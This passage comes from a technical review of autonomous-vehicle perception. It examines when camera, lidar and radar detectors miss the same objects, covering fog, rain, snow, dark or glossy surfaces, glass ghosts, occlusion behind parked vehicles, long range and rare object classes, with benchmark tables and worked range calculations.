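Of K-Radar's 58 sequences, 21 were classed as having a clear camera image, 28 a partly blocked one and 9 a fully blocked one. The two original networks didn't use the camera, yet one network's AP fell from 77.0% in clear sequences to 59.0% in fully blocked ones, and the other's fell from 68.8% to 38.8%. The same snow may have covered the camera and the lidar, but the sequences also differ in roads and traffic. Because both networks combine lidar with radar, the scores can't show which of the two sensors got worse.

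### Simulated weather on the same scenes

Simulated weather, like simulated darkness, leaves the roads and objects unchanged. In *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) added fog, rain and snow to KITTI, first to one sensor's data at a time and then to both. The results below are for VirConv, the most robust of the published networks they tested, on cars at the stronger weather setting. VirConv scored 87.9% without simulated weather.

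| Simulated weather | Lidar only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 85.1% | 82.9% | 76.9% |
| Rain | 77.0% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| Snow | 77.1% | 82.5% | 55.2% |

Rain in the lidar data lowered the score by 11 percentage points, and rain in the camera data lowered it by 5. Rain in both lowered it by 31 points, almost twice the sum of the separate losses. Snow had a similar effect. The network could apparently use one sensor to compensate when the weather degraded the other, but not when it degraded both. Tests that degrade one sensor at a time can therefore make a network look much safer in bad weather than it is.

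3D-CVF did not compensate this way. Rain in the lidar data alone lowered its score from 78.9% to 49.0%, and adding rain to the camera images lowered it only slightly further, to 48.1%. The network depended so heavily on lidar that its camera was little use as a backup.

Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, simulated up to five vehicles that share their sensor data. In light traffic, fog cut the average precision (AP) of a lidar network from 69.5% to 36.0% and that of a lidar-camera network from 67.4% to 33.0%. A radar-camera network stayed at about 61%. That result depends on the assumption that radar is robust to weather, because they knew of no validated model of how weather degrades radar data and so left it unchanged.

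In the same simulation, heavy rain of 40 mm an hour lowered the lidar network's score by only 6 points. The much larger losses on KITTI may be due to a different rain model or to the networks themselves, so neither simulation is enough to tell how much real rain matters. Yazgan and colleagues tested a lidar detector on real recordings from trucks, where its AP was 17.7% in clear or overcast weather and 25.8% in fog. They attribute the higher score in fog to the fact that those recordings were all made on motorways, with fewer vehicles and fewer hidden objects.

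### Which sensors share a cause

| Condition | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Yes, from physics and simulation | No sign | No sign |
| Rain | Likely, but the size is uncertain | Possible in heavy rain | Weak sign on K-Radar |
| Falling snow and sleet | Likely | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Snow or ice on the sensors | Yes, both lost their view on K-Radar | Possible, mainly if the snow is wet | Possible, mainly if the snow is wet |
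| Spray | Likely, but not measured | Unknown | Unknown |

The argument that camera and lidar fail together in fog is based mainly on physics. The same droplets weaken both kinds of light, and simulations show that detectors lose accuracy as a result. Lidar scores from real fog are mixed. The evidence for snow and ice on the sensors comes from the K-Radar car, whose camera and lidar lost their view in the same kinds of weather, but its recordings can't easily separate this effect from that of snow in the air. K-Radar has no category for spray, so the table's judgement on spray is based on how water scatters light and on the dirty film that spray leaves behind.

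None of these studies counts how often two detectors missed the same car, and average precision by weather can't replace that count. Researchers could run separate camera, lidar and radar detectors on K-Radar's foggy frames and compare their misses object by object. Using only foggy frames would avoid comparing mountain roads with city streets.

Radar's good results in bad weather also apply mainly to cars. In the table of K-Radar scores, Leitgeb and colleagues counted only cars up to 72 m ahead and within 6.4 m to either side. When they trained RADE-Net to detect several kinds of road user, its AP for pedestrians was 5.4% overall and 15.4% in fog. They attribute the low scores to the weak echoes from people, interference from larger objects nearby and the small number of pedestrians in K-Radar. On the View-of-Delft dataset, *L4DR* lists a higher pedestrian AP of 31.0% for a radar detector,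 but a lidar detector reached 55.6%. Current radar detectors would therefore often miss a pedestrian whom thick fog hides from both the camera and the lidar, even though the fog hardly affects the radar signal.

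## Dark, shiny and transparent surfaces

Sensors can miss a black car or a glass wall even in clear air, while still detecting the objects around it. The surface determines which sensors miss it, because "reflectivity" means a different property for camera, lidar and radar.

A camera needs contrast, a difference in brightness or colour between an object and its background. A black coat contrasts strongly with snow but very little with a dark road. A lidar needs the surface to send near-infrared light back to it. A surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects, can be quite different for infrared than for visible light, since some black dyes absorb infrared and others reflect most of it. A rough surface scatters light in all directions, including back to the lidar, while a smooth one reflects it away like a mirror unless the beam strikes it head-on.

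For radar, the property is the radar cross-section (RCS), which depends on an object's size, shape and material and on the radar's frequency. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines it for an object at distance r:

RCS = 4πr² × power density of the echo at the radar ÷ power density reaching the object

An object with a cross-section of 1 m² returns as much power to the sensor as an object that intercepts all the power crossing one square metre and scatters it evenly in all directions.

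As a rule of thumb, a surface struck head-on acts as a mirror if its bumps are smaller than an eighth of the wavelength. For a 905-nanometre lidar, that is about 0.1 micrometres, so glass, polished metal and still water act as mirrors. For radar, it is half a millimetre, so many walls and all car bodies do too. A large metal object can therefore be a weak radar target if it is angled so that it reflects the signal away from the radar. In *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging*, Prabhakara, Munir and colleagues (2021) found that a metal stop sign 76 cm across was a much weaker reflector than a person, probably because its flat face reflected most of the signal away from the radar.

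### How reflectance limits range

A lidar beam stays narrow, so nearly all its power reaches a large surface at any distance. Only the scattered light spreads out on the way back. For a rough surface that fills the beam, ignoring losses in the air:

power received ∝ reflectance ÷ distance²

A lidar detects a surface as long as the reflected power it receives exceeds a fixed minimum. This power is proportional to the surface's reflectance and falls with the square of distance, so the lidar's maximum range is proportional to the square root of reflectance. If reflectance drops from 80% to 10%, the range shrinks by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A lidar that can just detect the brighter surface at 200 m can detect the darker one only up to 71 m.

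Radar waves spread on the way out as well as on the way back, which gives the fourth-power law:

power received ∝ RCS ÷ distance⁴

With all else equal, a radar's maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section. If a radar can detect one object at up to 200 m, it can detect an object with an eighth of the cross-section at up to 119 m. The same drop in reflected power reduces radar range less than lidar range.

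In *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces*, Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues (2023) measured the distance to white and black plastic tubes with a small lidar, radar and depth camera. The lidar's range fell from 10 m on white to 3 m on black. The radar reached 7 m on white and 7.5 m on black, and the depth camera, which compares images from two lenses, reached 6 m on both. By the range relation, the lidar's drop means the white tubes returned at least 11 times as much light as the black ones. With a red laser, they measured a ratio between about 2 and 31, depending on the light's polarisation. This is compatible with the lidar result, although the tubes may reflect infrared differently.

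They also raced a one-tenth-scale model car around a track with white barriers along one half and black along the other. With lidar alone, the car averaged 7.73 seconds a lap. Using radar data wherever the lidar returned nothing slowed it to 8.01 seconds, while using the depth camera instead made it slightly faster, at 7.69. The radar kept its range on black tubes but also gave more false readings there at close distances, so a sensor that still detects the surface isn't necessarily a good substitute.

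A dark surface reduces a lidar's range more than its accuracy. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), a black target about 2.4 m away returned a weaker signal, but its measured distance was only about 2 cm shorter than for targets in other colours.

### Dark and glossy cars

Car paint combines a pigment with a glossy clear coat. The pigment scatters light back to the lidar, while the coat reflects some of the light like a mirror. Black pigment scatters very little, so a black car may return a usable signal only from the few places where its body faces the beam.

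Prabhakara and colleagues recorded how far away a 16-beam lidar, rated for 100 m, could still detect different objects:

| Object | Farthest detection |
|---|---|
| Front of a car without a number plate | 25–50 m, depending on paint and angle |
| Person | 64 m |
| Rear of a car with a number plate | 114 m |
| Stop sign | 115 m |

Between 30 and 50 m, the front of the car returned at most one point. Prabhakara and colleagues suspect mirror-like reflection from the bodywork. The wide spacing of the beams can't be the main reason, because a person and a stop sign are both smaller than a car.

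*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) includes a photograph of a black car and a white car side by side on a rainy day. Both are clearly visible in the camera image, but the white car has a normal set of lidar points and the black one has almost none. A camera could correct this lidar miss, but one scene doesn't show how often such misses happen. That study and *Robo3D* (2023) both simulate the problem by deleting lidar points from vehicles. This tests how a network performs when points are missing, but it doesn't measure how often dark paint causes points to go missing.

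The labels in the usual datasets, nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo, don't record paint colour. To compare detection rates for dark and light cars, someone would first have to sort the cars by colour using the camera images.

### Glass, mirrors and wet roads

Glass lets most light through, reflects some like a mirror and scatters very little. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) describes three possible results when a lidar beam hits it. If the beam strikes almost head-on, the pane may return enough light for the lidar to detect it. If the light passes through and hits something behind the pane, the lidar records that object and misses the glass. The light can also bounce off the glass, hit an object in front of it and return the same way. The lidar then places that object behind the glass, where there is nothing. *3DRef* (2024), a dataset of reflective surfaces in buildings, confirms the effect of angle.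 Its glass and mirrors gave more direct returns when the beam was close to perpendicular and more reflections when it struck at a shallow angle.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m in front of a shop window. A lidar beam that bounces off the window produces a ghost 3 m behind the glass. A camera records the pedestrian's reflection in the same place. If the camera's network doesn't recognise the window as glass, both sensors could report the same non-existent person. The method of Vats and colleagues, which checks lidar reports against camera detections, might then keep the ghost.

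Radar produces ghosts in the same way, and Possenti and colleagues list multipath reflections from highly reflective surroundings as a cause of false obstacles. Many surfaces that reflect radar like a mirror, such as a smooth concrete wall, are matt at the wavelengths cameras and lidars use, so neither should repeat the ghost. But polished metal, such as the side of a steel tanker, reflects visible light, laser light and radar waves, so all three sensors could in principle report the same reflected car. This follows from the physics, but none of these studies measured it.

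Wet roads are also partial mirrors. The beam from a lidar 1.8 m above the road hits the surface 40 m ahead at an angle of only 2.6°. Dry asphalt scatters some of the light back, but a smooth film of water reflects about three-quarters of it forwards. The lidar can miss the road surface there, and if the reflected beam hits a car, the lidar records a second car below the road. A detector can reject this ghost if the height of the road is known, but that is harder to establish when the road returns few points. The camera records an upside-down image of the car in the same place. Rain makes less difference to radar, because even dry asphalt acts as a mirror for a 4 mm wave at such a shallow angle.

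### Road signs and other retroreflectors

A retroreflector sends light back to its source from almost any angle. US rules require retroreflective material on street signs so that drivers can read them by headlight, and number plates and safety clothing often have it too. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) reports that street signs usually return much stronger lidar signals than their surroundings and uses this difference to detect them.

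A retroreflective sign can return enough light to saturate the lidar's receiver. Light scattered inside the sensor, or the faint edge of a neighbouring beam, may then produce extra points around the sign, which make it look larger than it is and can hide a pedestrian standing next to it. At night, the sign can also reflect the car's headlights straight back and overexpose part of the camera image. Camera and lidar could therefore fail in the same direction at the same moment. Radar should be unaffected, since the beads or prisms in the sign's surface are much smaller than its wavelength.

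### A pedestrian beside a car

Radar's main difficulty with reflectivity is that a strong echo can hide a weak one. The Joint Research Centre's *Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans* (2013) found in laboratory measurements at 24 and 77 GHz that a person's height had a significant effect on the echo, while clothing had very little unless it was very thick. *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (2019) found that at 24 GHz the average echo was strongest from the front, so a pedestrian crossing the road, whom the radar sees from the side, returns a weaker echo on average. A car's echo varies far more with angle. In tests by Prabhakara and colleagues at a distance of 4 m, it was up to 21 times weaker from some angles than from others.

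If a parked car has a radar cross-section of 10 m² and a pedestrian has one of 0.5 m², then by the fourth-power law, a radar that can just detect the car at 200 m can detect the pedestrian, standing alone, at up to 95 m. At 40 m, the pedestrian should be easy to detect, but the car may still hide them in two ways.

An antenna array responds most strongly in the direction it is measuring (the main lobe) and weakly in others (the side lobes). In a simple array, the strongest side lobe has about 1/21 of the main lobe's power. The car's echo is 20 times as strong as the pedestrian's, so its side lobe is about as strong as the pedestrian's echo. Designers can weaken the side lobes, but this makes the angular resolution coarser. Prabhakara and colleagues show that side lobes from buildings and other strong reflectors also produce ghosts at the reflector's range but in the wrong direction.

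The car can also raise the threshold that a radar uses to filter out noise. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* describes how radars usually adapt this threshold to the signal in nearby cells. Suppose the radar averages 16 cells with a background level of 1 and accepts any signal above ten times the average. A pedestrian with a signal level of 100 exceeds the threshold of 10. If one of the 16 cells contains the car, with a level of 2,000, the average rises to about 126 and the threshold to about 1,260, so the radar discards the pedestrian's signal.

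Radar can more easily distinguish a person from a parked car when the person is walking towards or away from it, because their radial speeds differ. The radar system built by Prabhakara and colleagues, aided by a camera, located stationary people up to 60 m away and moving people up to 229 m away.

### Reflective clothing in braking tests

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, January 2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Three 2023 cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. All three braking systems used cameras, and two also used radar. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The average light level at the crossing was 0, 10 or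 20 lux.

The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much the cars slowed on average before impact with low-beam headlights. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, so the table shows only the other two:

| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
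|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Although the strips on the black clothing were bright, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have looked like separate pieces instead of one human shape. They ran each condition only a few times and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

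Tests of whole cars don't show which sensor failed. With the mannequin in black and no street lighting, switching to high beams raised the average speed reduction from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda. Headlights don't change a radar echo, so the camera must have made the difference. But the speed reductions would look the same whether the radar missed the mannequin or detected it while the software waited for the camera to confirm a pedestrian. The Honda and the Mazda were presumably the two cars with radar, since Subaru's system at the time used a pair of forward cameras. If so, a second type of sensor didn't prevent their failures.

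AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a follow-up by the American Automobile Association, tested four newer cars with fluorescent work clothes that had reflective strips. The table shows how many of five runs at night ended without a collision:

| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
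| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If clothing made no difference, all three braking runs would still be ones with ordinary clothes about one time in 12, so this result could be chance. By day, the Accord avoided the mannequin in all ten runs. Reflective clothing therefore isn't a problem for every system, and where it may be one, the problem seems to depend on the combination with darkness and headlights.

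### Surfaces that defeat two sensors

The object that a camera and a lidar are most likely to both miss because of its surface is a dark one at night. Studies have tested only parts of this case. Lötscher and colleagues tested a lidar on black plastic, and Kidd and Spivey tested cars without lidar on a mannequin in black clothes. Neither study compared a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same dark target at night.

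An invented example shows what such a comparison might find. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians wear clothes that are dark in both visible and infrared light. The lidar misses 15% of them and 5% of everyone else, and at night the camera misses 40% and 20%. If the two sensors' errors are independent within each group, both sensors miss 6% of the people in dark clothes and 1% of the others. The joint-miss ratio over all pedestrians is only 1.14, so an average over everyone would hardly show that people in dark clothes are six times as likely to go undetected.

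The claims that glass can produce the same ghosts in camera and lidar data, and that a road sign can dazzle both sensors at night, are also inferences from physics. *3DRef* contains both camera images and lidar scans of reflective surfaces, so researchers could use it for a first count of shared ghosts, though only in indoor scenes.

The worst case for all three sensors is probably a person in dark clothes standing beside a parked car at night. The camera has little contrast, the car's echo can hide the person from the radar, and the dark clothes shorten the lidar's range. Whether the lidar can detect the person at 40 m depends on how much of its light the clothes reflect. A lidar that can just detect a surface reflecting 80% of its light at 200 m can detect clothes that reflect 10% at up to 71 m, but clothes that reflect 2% only at up to 32 m.

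## Occlusion and distance

A child behind a parked van can be undetectable to all three sensors, regardless of clothing or weather, because the van's metal body blocks visible light, laser pulses and radar waves. Using different kinds of sensor doesn't help if they are all in nearly the same place.

### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a car is driving towards a van parked on the right. The car's sensors are on its centre line, 2 m to the left of the van's side. A child 1.1 m tall walks towards the road, 1 m beyond the far end of the van. The child comes into view on crossing the straight line that runs from the sensor past the van's far corner. At that moment, the child still has this far to walk before emerging past the van's side:

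remaining distance = sideways distance from sensor to van × child's distance beyond van ÷ sensor's distance to the far corner

For a windscreen camera 20 m from the corner, this is 2 × 1 ÷ 20, or 10 cm. It is 9.5 cm for a lidar on the roof, 1 m behind the camera, and 11.1 cm for a radar in the bumper, 2 m ahead of the camera. A child walking at 1.5 m/s covers the 1.6 cm between the lidar's line and the radar's in about a hundredth of a second.

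Mounting height makes little difference either. If the van is 2.4 m tall, a lidar at 1.8 m and a camera at 1.4 m are both too low to see over it. A sensor 20 m away would need to be 28 m above the road to see the top of the child's head. If the obstacle is a car 1.45 m tall, the lidar can detect only what is above about 1.43 m just beyond it, and the camera only what is above about 1.46 m, so both could see an adult's head but not the child.

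The differences grow as the car gets closer. When the camera is 5 m from the corner, the child comes into the camera's view 40 cm before emerging, the lidar's at 33 cm and the radar's at 67 cm. But a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop on a dry road after it starts braking.

### Hidden, partly hidden and far away

No sensor receives a direct signal from a fully hidden object, so a sharper camera or a stronger laser doesn't help. Benchmark scores barely reflect this problem because evaluations usually exclude objects with no lidar or radar points.

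Distance weakens the signal gradually, and at a different rate for each sensor. When an object is twice as far away, its image covers a quarter as many pixels. A lidar with evenly spaced beams gets a quarter as many returns from it, each with a quarter of the power. The radar echo has a sixteenth of the power. A strong echo from a car can lose much of its power and still exceed the detection threshold, so the radar doesn't necessarily fail first.

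Partial occlusion removes some of the signal at any distance. A half-hidden car at 40 m gets about as many lidar points as a fully visible car at 57 m. The half-hidden car may still be harder to detect, because the network has to recognise an incomplete shape and estimate where the hidden half ends.

### Detection by visibility

The nuScenes annotators estimated how much of each object was visible in the camera images. Baek, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, used these estimates to break down the AP of CMT, a network that combines camera and lidar data:

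| Visible share | Objects | All classes (mAP) | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 23,437 | 25.9% | 49.7% | 56.8% | 19.0% |
| 40–60% | 12,779 | 33.1% | 64.8% | 64.0% | 29.4% |
| 60–80% | 17,815 | 50.8% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 48.5% |
| 80–100% | 67,830 | 75.6% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 83.6% |

Even with both sensors, the network scored about a third as high on the least visible objects as on the most visible. Baek and colleagues changed CMT to use image outlines and lidar points together when choosing where to look for objects. This raised mAP by 1.4 percentage points for the least visible objects and 0.7 points for the most visible, so most of the gap remained.

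These scores don't show how camera-only, lidar-only or radar-only detectors compare at each level of visibility. They may also exaggerate the effect of occlusion. A ghost has no visibility level, so if the scoring counts every ghost at every level, levels with few objects get lower scores. Hidden objects may also be farther away on average, so distance may explain part of the effect.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) avoids both problems by grouping nuScenes objects by visibility and distance, then measuring the share in each group for which a method places a box within 4 m. The method outlines objects in the image and then fits boxes to the lidar points inside each outline. It found 96% of objects that were near and fully visible, but 33% of those in the farthest and most hidden group. The share fell with distance at every level of visibility, and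 with occlusion at every distance.

This method needs no training on driving data, so its misses can't come from gaps in the nuScenes training labels. Shared training data may make ordinary camera and lidar detectors miss more of the same objects, but hidden and distant objects are hard to detect even for a method that doesn't use it.

### Detection by distance

An older study by engineers at Bosch allows a comparison of all three sensors on the same recordings. Drews, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFusion*, trained separate detectors for camera, radar and lidar, as well as networks that combined them. The table shows AP for cars up to 140 m away, with different limits on the error in position:

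| Sensors | Within 0.5 m | Within 2 m | Within 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1.1% | 14.4% | 27.6% |
| Radar | 3.6% | 30.4% | 36.4% |
| Camera and radar | 6.2% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| Lidar | 58.8% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Lidar and camera | 61.3% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| All three | 61.1% | 84.9% | 85.8% |

With the 4 m limit, the camera detector scored higher than the radar detector between 10 and 35 m, but its score fell steeply beyond that. Much of the fall probably came from cars that the camera detector recognised but put in the wrong place, since a 5% error in distance at 100 m is 5 m, which is over the limit.

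In another test that supports this explanation, Drews and colleagues used lidar points to decide where the camera-radar network's image features belonged on its map of the road. The network's AP rose by up to 40 percentage points, and beyond 70 m it outperformed the lidar detector, although it had never trained with lidar points. The images therefore contained useful information about distant cars, but the network couldn't place that information accurately on its own.

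Adding the camera also improved detection at long range. The lidar detector found more than half of the cars only within 85 m, or when a car had more than 17 lidar points. With the camera, eight points were enough, and recall was still nearly 60% at 140 m. Between 200 and 225 m, average precision was 16.4% for lidar alone and 29.5% for lidar and camera, although both networks had trained only on cars up to 140 m away.

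This seems to conflict with the nuScenes count, in which a separate camera detector found only 6% of the objects beyond 50 m that the lidar detector had missed. The datasets and scoring rules differ, and so do the tasks. A separate camera detector has to estimate the distance itself, whereas a combined network needs only a few lidar points to locate a car visible in the image. A camera can therefore improve a combined network at long range even if it would be a poor backup on its own.

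In recent results, detection still gets much worse with distance. *QSRadar* (2026) includes scores for Sparse4D-Radar, a camera-radar network, on MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. The network's average precision (AP) for cars was 87% within 25 m, 72% at 25–50 m, 66% at 50–100 m and 57% at 100–150 m.

Speed measurements can partly make up for sparse lidar points. *AevaScenes* (2026) tested detectors on data from a lidar that measures radial speed directly. For vehicles 200–400 m away with 5–10 points each, adding the speed measurements raised AP by 26 to 33 percentage points when the detectors used a single frame. With five frames, the gain was 6 to 7 percentage points, probably because successive frames already show which points move together.

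Better hardware hasn't solved long-range detection. In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) argue that long range matters because a fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h needs more than 150–200 m to stop. They equipped trucks with ten lidars, ten 4D radars and at least eleven 8-megapixel cameras, and their dataset labels objects up to 400 m away. Beyond 150 m, the performance of existing methods fell by 31% to 99% on various 3D perception tasks.

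Ghilotti and colleagues attribute poor detection at long range partly to training and network design. Most driving datasets have few labels beyond 70–100 m, and many networks use a map of the surroundings whose size grows with the square of its range. Camera and lidar detectors can both perform poorly at 200 m because neither has learned from enough distant objects. More labelled data can reduce this weakness, but it cannot help a sensor see behind a van.

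### Partly hidden parked cars

Radar has particular trouble with partly hidden objects that don't move. Drews and colleagues show a scene in which their radar detector missed parked cars that the camera-radar network found. Radar can't use radial speed to tell a parked car from walls and kerbs, and a car partly hidden by another returns fewer echoes.

In another scene, the lidar-camera network found heavily occluded parked cars that the lidar detector missed. A camera may recognise a strip of roof and a rear window from their outline even when few laser points land on them. These single examples suggest that different sensors can still compensate for one another when part of an object is in view, but the study doesn't give scores by visibility.

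### Radar reflections around obstacles

Radar can sometimes detect a person who is completely hidden, because the reflections that produce ghosts can also carry its signal around a corner and back. The person then appears to be behind the wall that reflected the signal, but software can use the wall's position to calculate where the person really is.

In *Seeing Around Street Corners*, Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues (2019) tested whether radars in a car's front bumper could detect hidden pedestrians and cyclists. They recorded 100 sequences in 21 outdoor settings, where the signal bounced off house walls, garage doors, parked cars or a guard rail. The pedestrians and cyclists carried devices that recorded their true positions. A lidar located the reflecting surface, and a neural network then detected and tracked people from several successive radar frames.

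On four scenes kept out of training, average precision was 68% for hidden pedestrians and 62% for hidden cyclists when detections needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as correct. At an overlap of 0.5, it fell to 45% for pedestrians and 29% for cyclists. A tracking score that counts misses, false detections and confused identities was 0.58 for hidden people and 0.85 for visible ones, where 1 is perfect. The method uses radial speed to separate people from reflections of fixed objects, so it wouldn't detect a child standing still.

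In *Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion*, Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila (2023) ran tests in conditions closer to ordinary traffic. Their car drove through streets in Delft at about 14 km/h, past more than 100 different parked vehicles. In 501 recordings, a person behind a vehicle either walked out or stayed there, as instructed. The car had a radar behind the front bumper and a stereo camera on the windscreen.

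On average, the combined system became at least 50% confident that a pedestrian was present 0.26 seconds earlier than a camera-only system. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.6 m in that time. The gain was 0.30 seconds for pedestrians behind cars but only 0.12 seconds for those behind vans. Palffy and colleagues think that radar waves travelled under the parked vehicles, which is harder under a long van.

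Only part of the gain came from radar. The combined system also mapped the areas that parked vehicles hid from view, and it didn't treat a lack of detections there as strong evidence that nobody was present. Without this map, radar and camera together were only about 0.11 seconds faster than the camera alone. Some of that difference may have come from harsh light that affected the camera, or from the radar's position at the front of the car.

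Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, reported longer warnings on a purpose-built test site. A radar on the corner of the bumper detected people between two parked vehicles 0.95 to 1.9 seconds before they were fully visible to the camera, but they were only 6 to 7 m away. Accuracy was lower when another pedestrian was in plain view, because that person's body blocked some signals and reflected others, producing ghost detections.

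Such a radar isn't an independent backup for the camera. Kim and colleagues use the camera to locate the parked vehicles that reflect the radar signal. If the camera misses one, the software can treat a reflected signal as a direct one and put the pedestrian in the wrong place. Scheiner and colleagues' system depends on lidar in a similar way.

More recent work is still highly controlled. In *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) tracked a hidden robot with an average error of about 9 cm, but indoors, with a stationary radar facing a sheet of drywall. They also note that the speed signal can weaken when the target slows down or stops.

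None of these four studies measured how often radar detects people who step out unprompted in ordinary traffic. Palffy and colleagues instructed their participants because unscripted recordings contain few such events. The rate of ghost detections on a busy street also matters, because a car that brakes for every faint reflection from behind a parked vehicle would be hard to use.

### Sensors in other places

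A sensor with a different line of sight, even another camera, can detect objects hidden behind a van. Suppose 5% of pedestrians near the road are completely hidden from a car, and its camera, lidar and radar each independently miss 10% of the rest. Together, the three sensors would miss about 5.1% of pedestrians.

Adding a fourth kind of sensor to the same car, with the same 10% miss rate, would lower the joint-miss rate from 5.1% to 5.01%. A roadside camera that had a clear view of four-fifths of the hidden pedestrians and missed 10% of those would lower it from 5.1% to about 1.5%, not counting any other pedestrians it detected.

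Moving a sensor to another position on the car helps much less. In the child example, a camera mounted 0.8 m further left would see the child 14 cm before they emerged, instead of 10 cm. A camera on the opposite pavement or on an oncoming car could see the child much earlier, unless another vehicle is parked in the way.

Connected vehicles can share what they detect, and in simulations by Yazgan and colleagues, vehicles up to 70 m apart did so. The simulations were designed to measure the effect of weather, so they don't show how many more hidden pedestrians vehicles would detect by sharing. A second vehicle can detect what a van hides from the first, but the fog results showed that sharing doesn't stop fog from degrading detection when all the lidars are in it.

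Sharing also works only where another vehicle or a roadside unit is present, and Kim and colleagues point to the cost of maintaining roadside equipment. Sharing adds new common causes of failure. One failed radio link can remove every outside view at once, and a message that arrives a tenth of a second late misplaces a cyclist riding at 20 km/h by more than half a metre.

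## Rare object classes

A roadside camera can capture a stroller that a van hides from the car, but the camera's detection network still has to recognise the stroller. If every network was trained on recordings with few strollers, they can all miss one in plain view.

### One set of labels for every sensor

Developers often train camera and lidar detectors on data from the same drives, so both learn from the same labeled boxes. If few of those boxes contain strollers, both detectors have few examples of strollers.

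The networks also share a list of classes. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, produces a map of the surroundings for each class, which scores how likely an object of that class is to be at each location. An object whose class isn't on the list has no map and counts as background during training, so the network learns to give it low scores on every map.

The standard nuScenes benchmark uses ten classes, although annotators labelled more. It leaves out strollers and debris, and it merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". Camera and lidar networks trained on those ten classes both learn to treat strollers as background.

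An overturned truck belongs to a common class but looks unlike almost every other truck, while a horse on the road belongs to none of the ten classes. Missing either one has little or no effect on the usual scores. If one truck in 10,000 lies on its side, a detector that misses every overturned truck loses 0.01 percentage points of recall for trucks. Missing the horse has no effect because horses are not scored.

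Even so, unfamiliar objects can make up a large share of joint misses. Suppose 1% of objects are unfamiliar, and a camera and a lidar detector each miss 80% of those and 10% of the rest, independently within each group. Each detector's recall is 89.3%, only slightly below its 90% on familiar objects. Yet the unfamiliar 1% accounts for 39% of all joint misses, and the joint-miss ratio is 1.42. If the camera network had been trained on different images and missed only 20% of the unfamiliar objects, the ratio would be 1.06.

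### Scores by class frequency

Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, retrained existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes. The most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. They sorted the classes into three groups:

- Common classes have more than 50,000 labels each. They are cars, adults, trucks, barriers and traffic cones.
- Medium classes have 5,000 to 50,000, and include bicycles, buses, construction vehicles and construction workers.
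- Rare classes have fewer than 5,000. They are strollers, children, police officers, emergency vehicles, debris and personal mobility devices.

Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, continued this work and have since added detectors published up to 2026. The table shows mAP for each group:

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
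| FCOS3D (2021) | Camera | 39.0% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| DenseBEV (2026) | Camera | 54.9% | 33.1% | 4.7% |
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 76.4% | 43.1% | 3.5% |
| BEVFusion, lidar only (2023) | Lidar | 72.5% | 48.0% | 10.6% |
| FSHNet (2025) | Lidar | 79.2% | 47.6% | 3.3% |
| CCF (2026) | Both | 79.8% | 56.2% | 9.2% |
| FOMO-3D (2025) | Both | 79.9% | 59.6% | 27.6% |
| CenterPoint with Co-DINO | Both | 80.7% | 64.0% | 29.2% |

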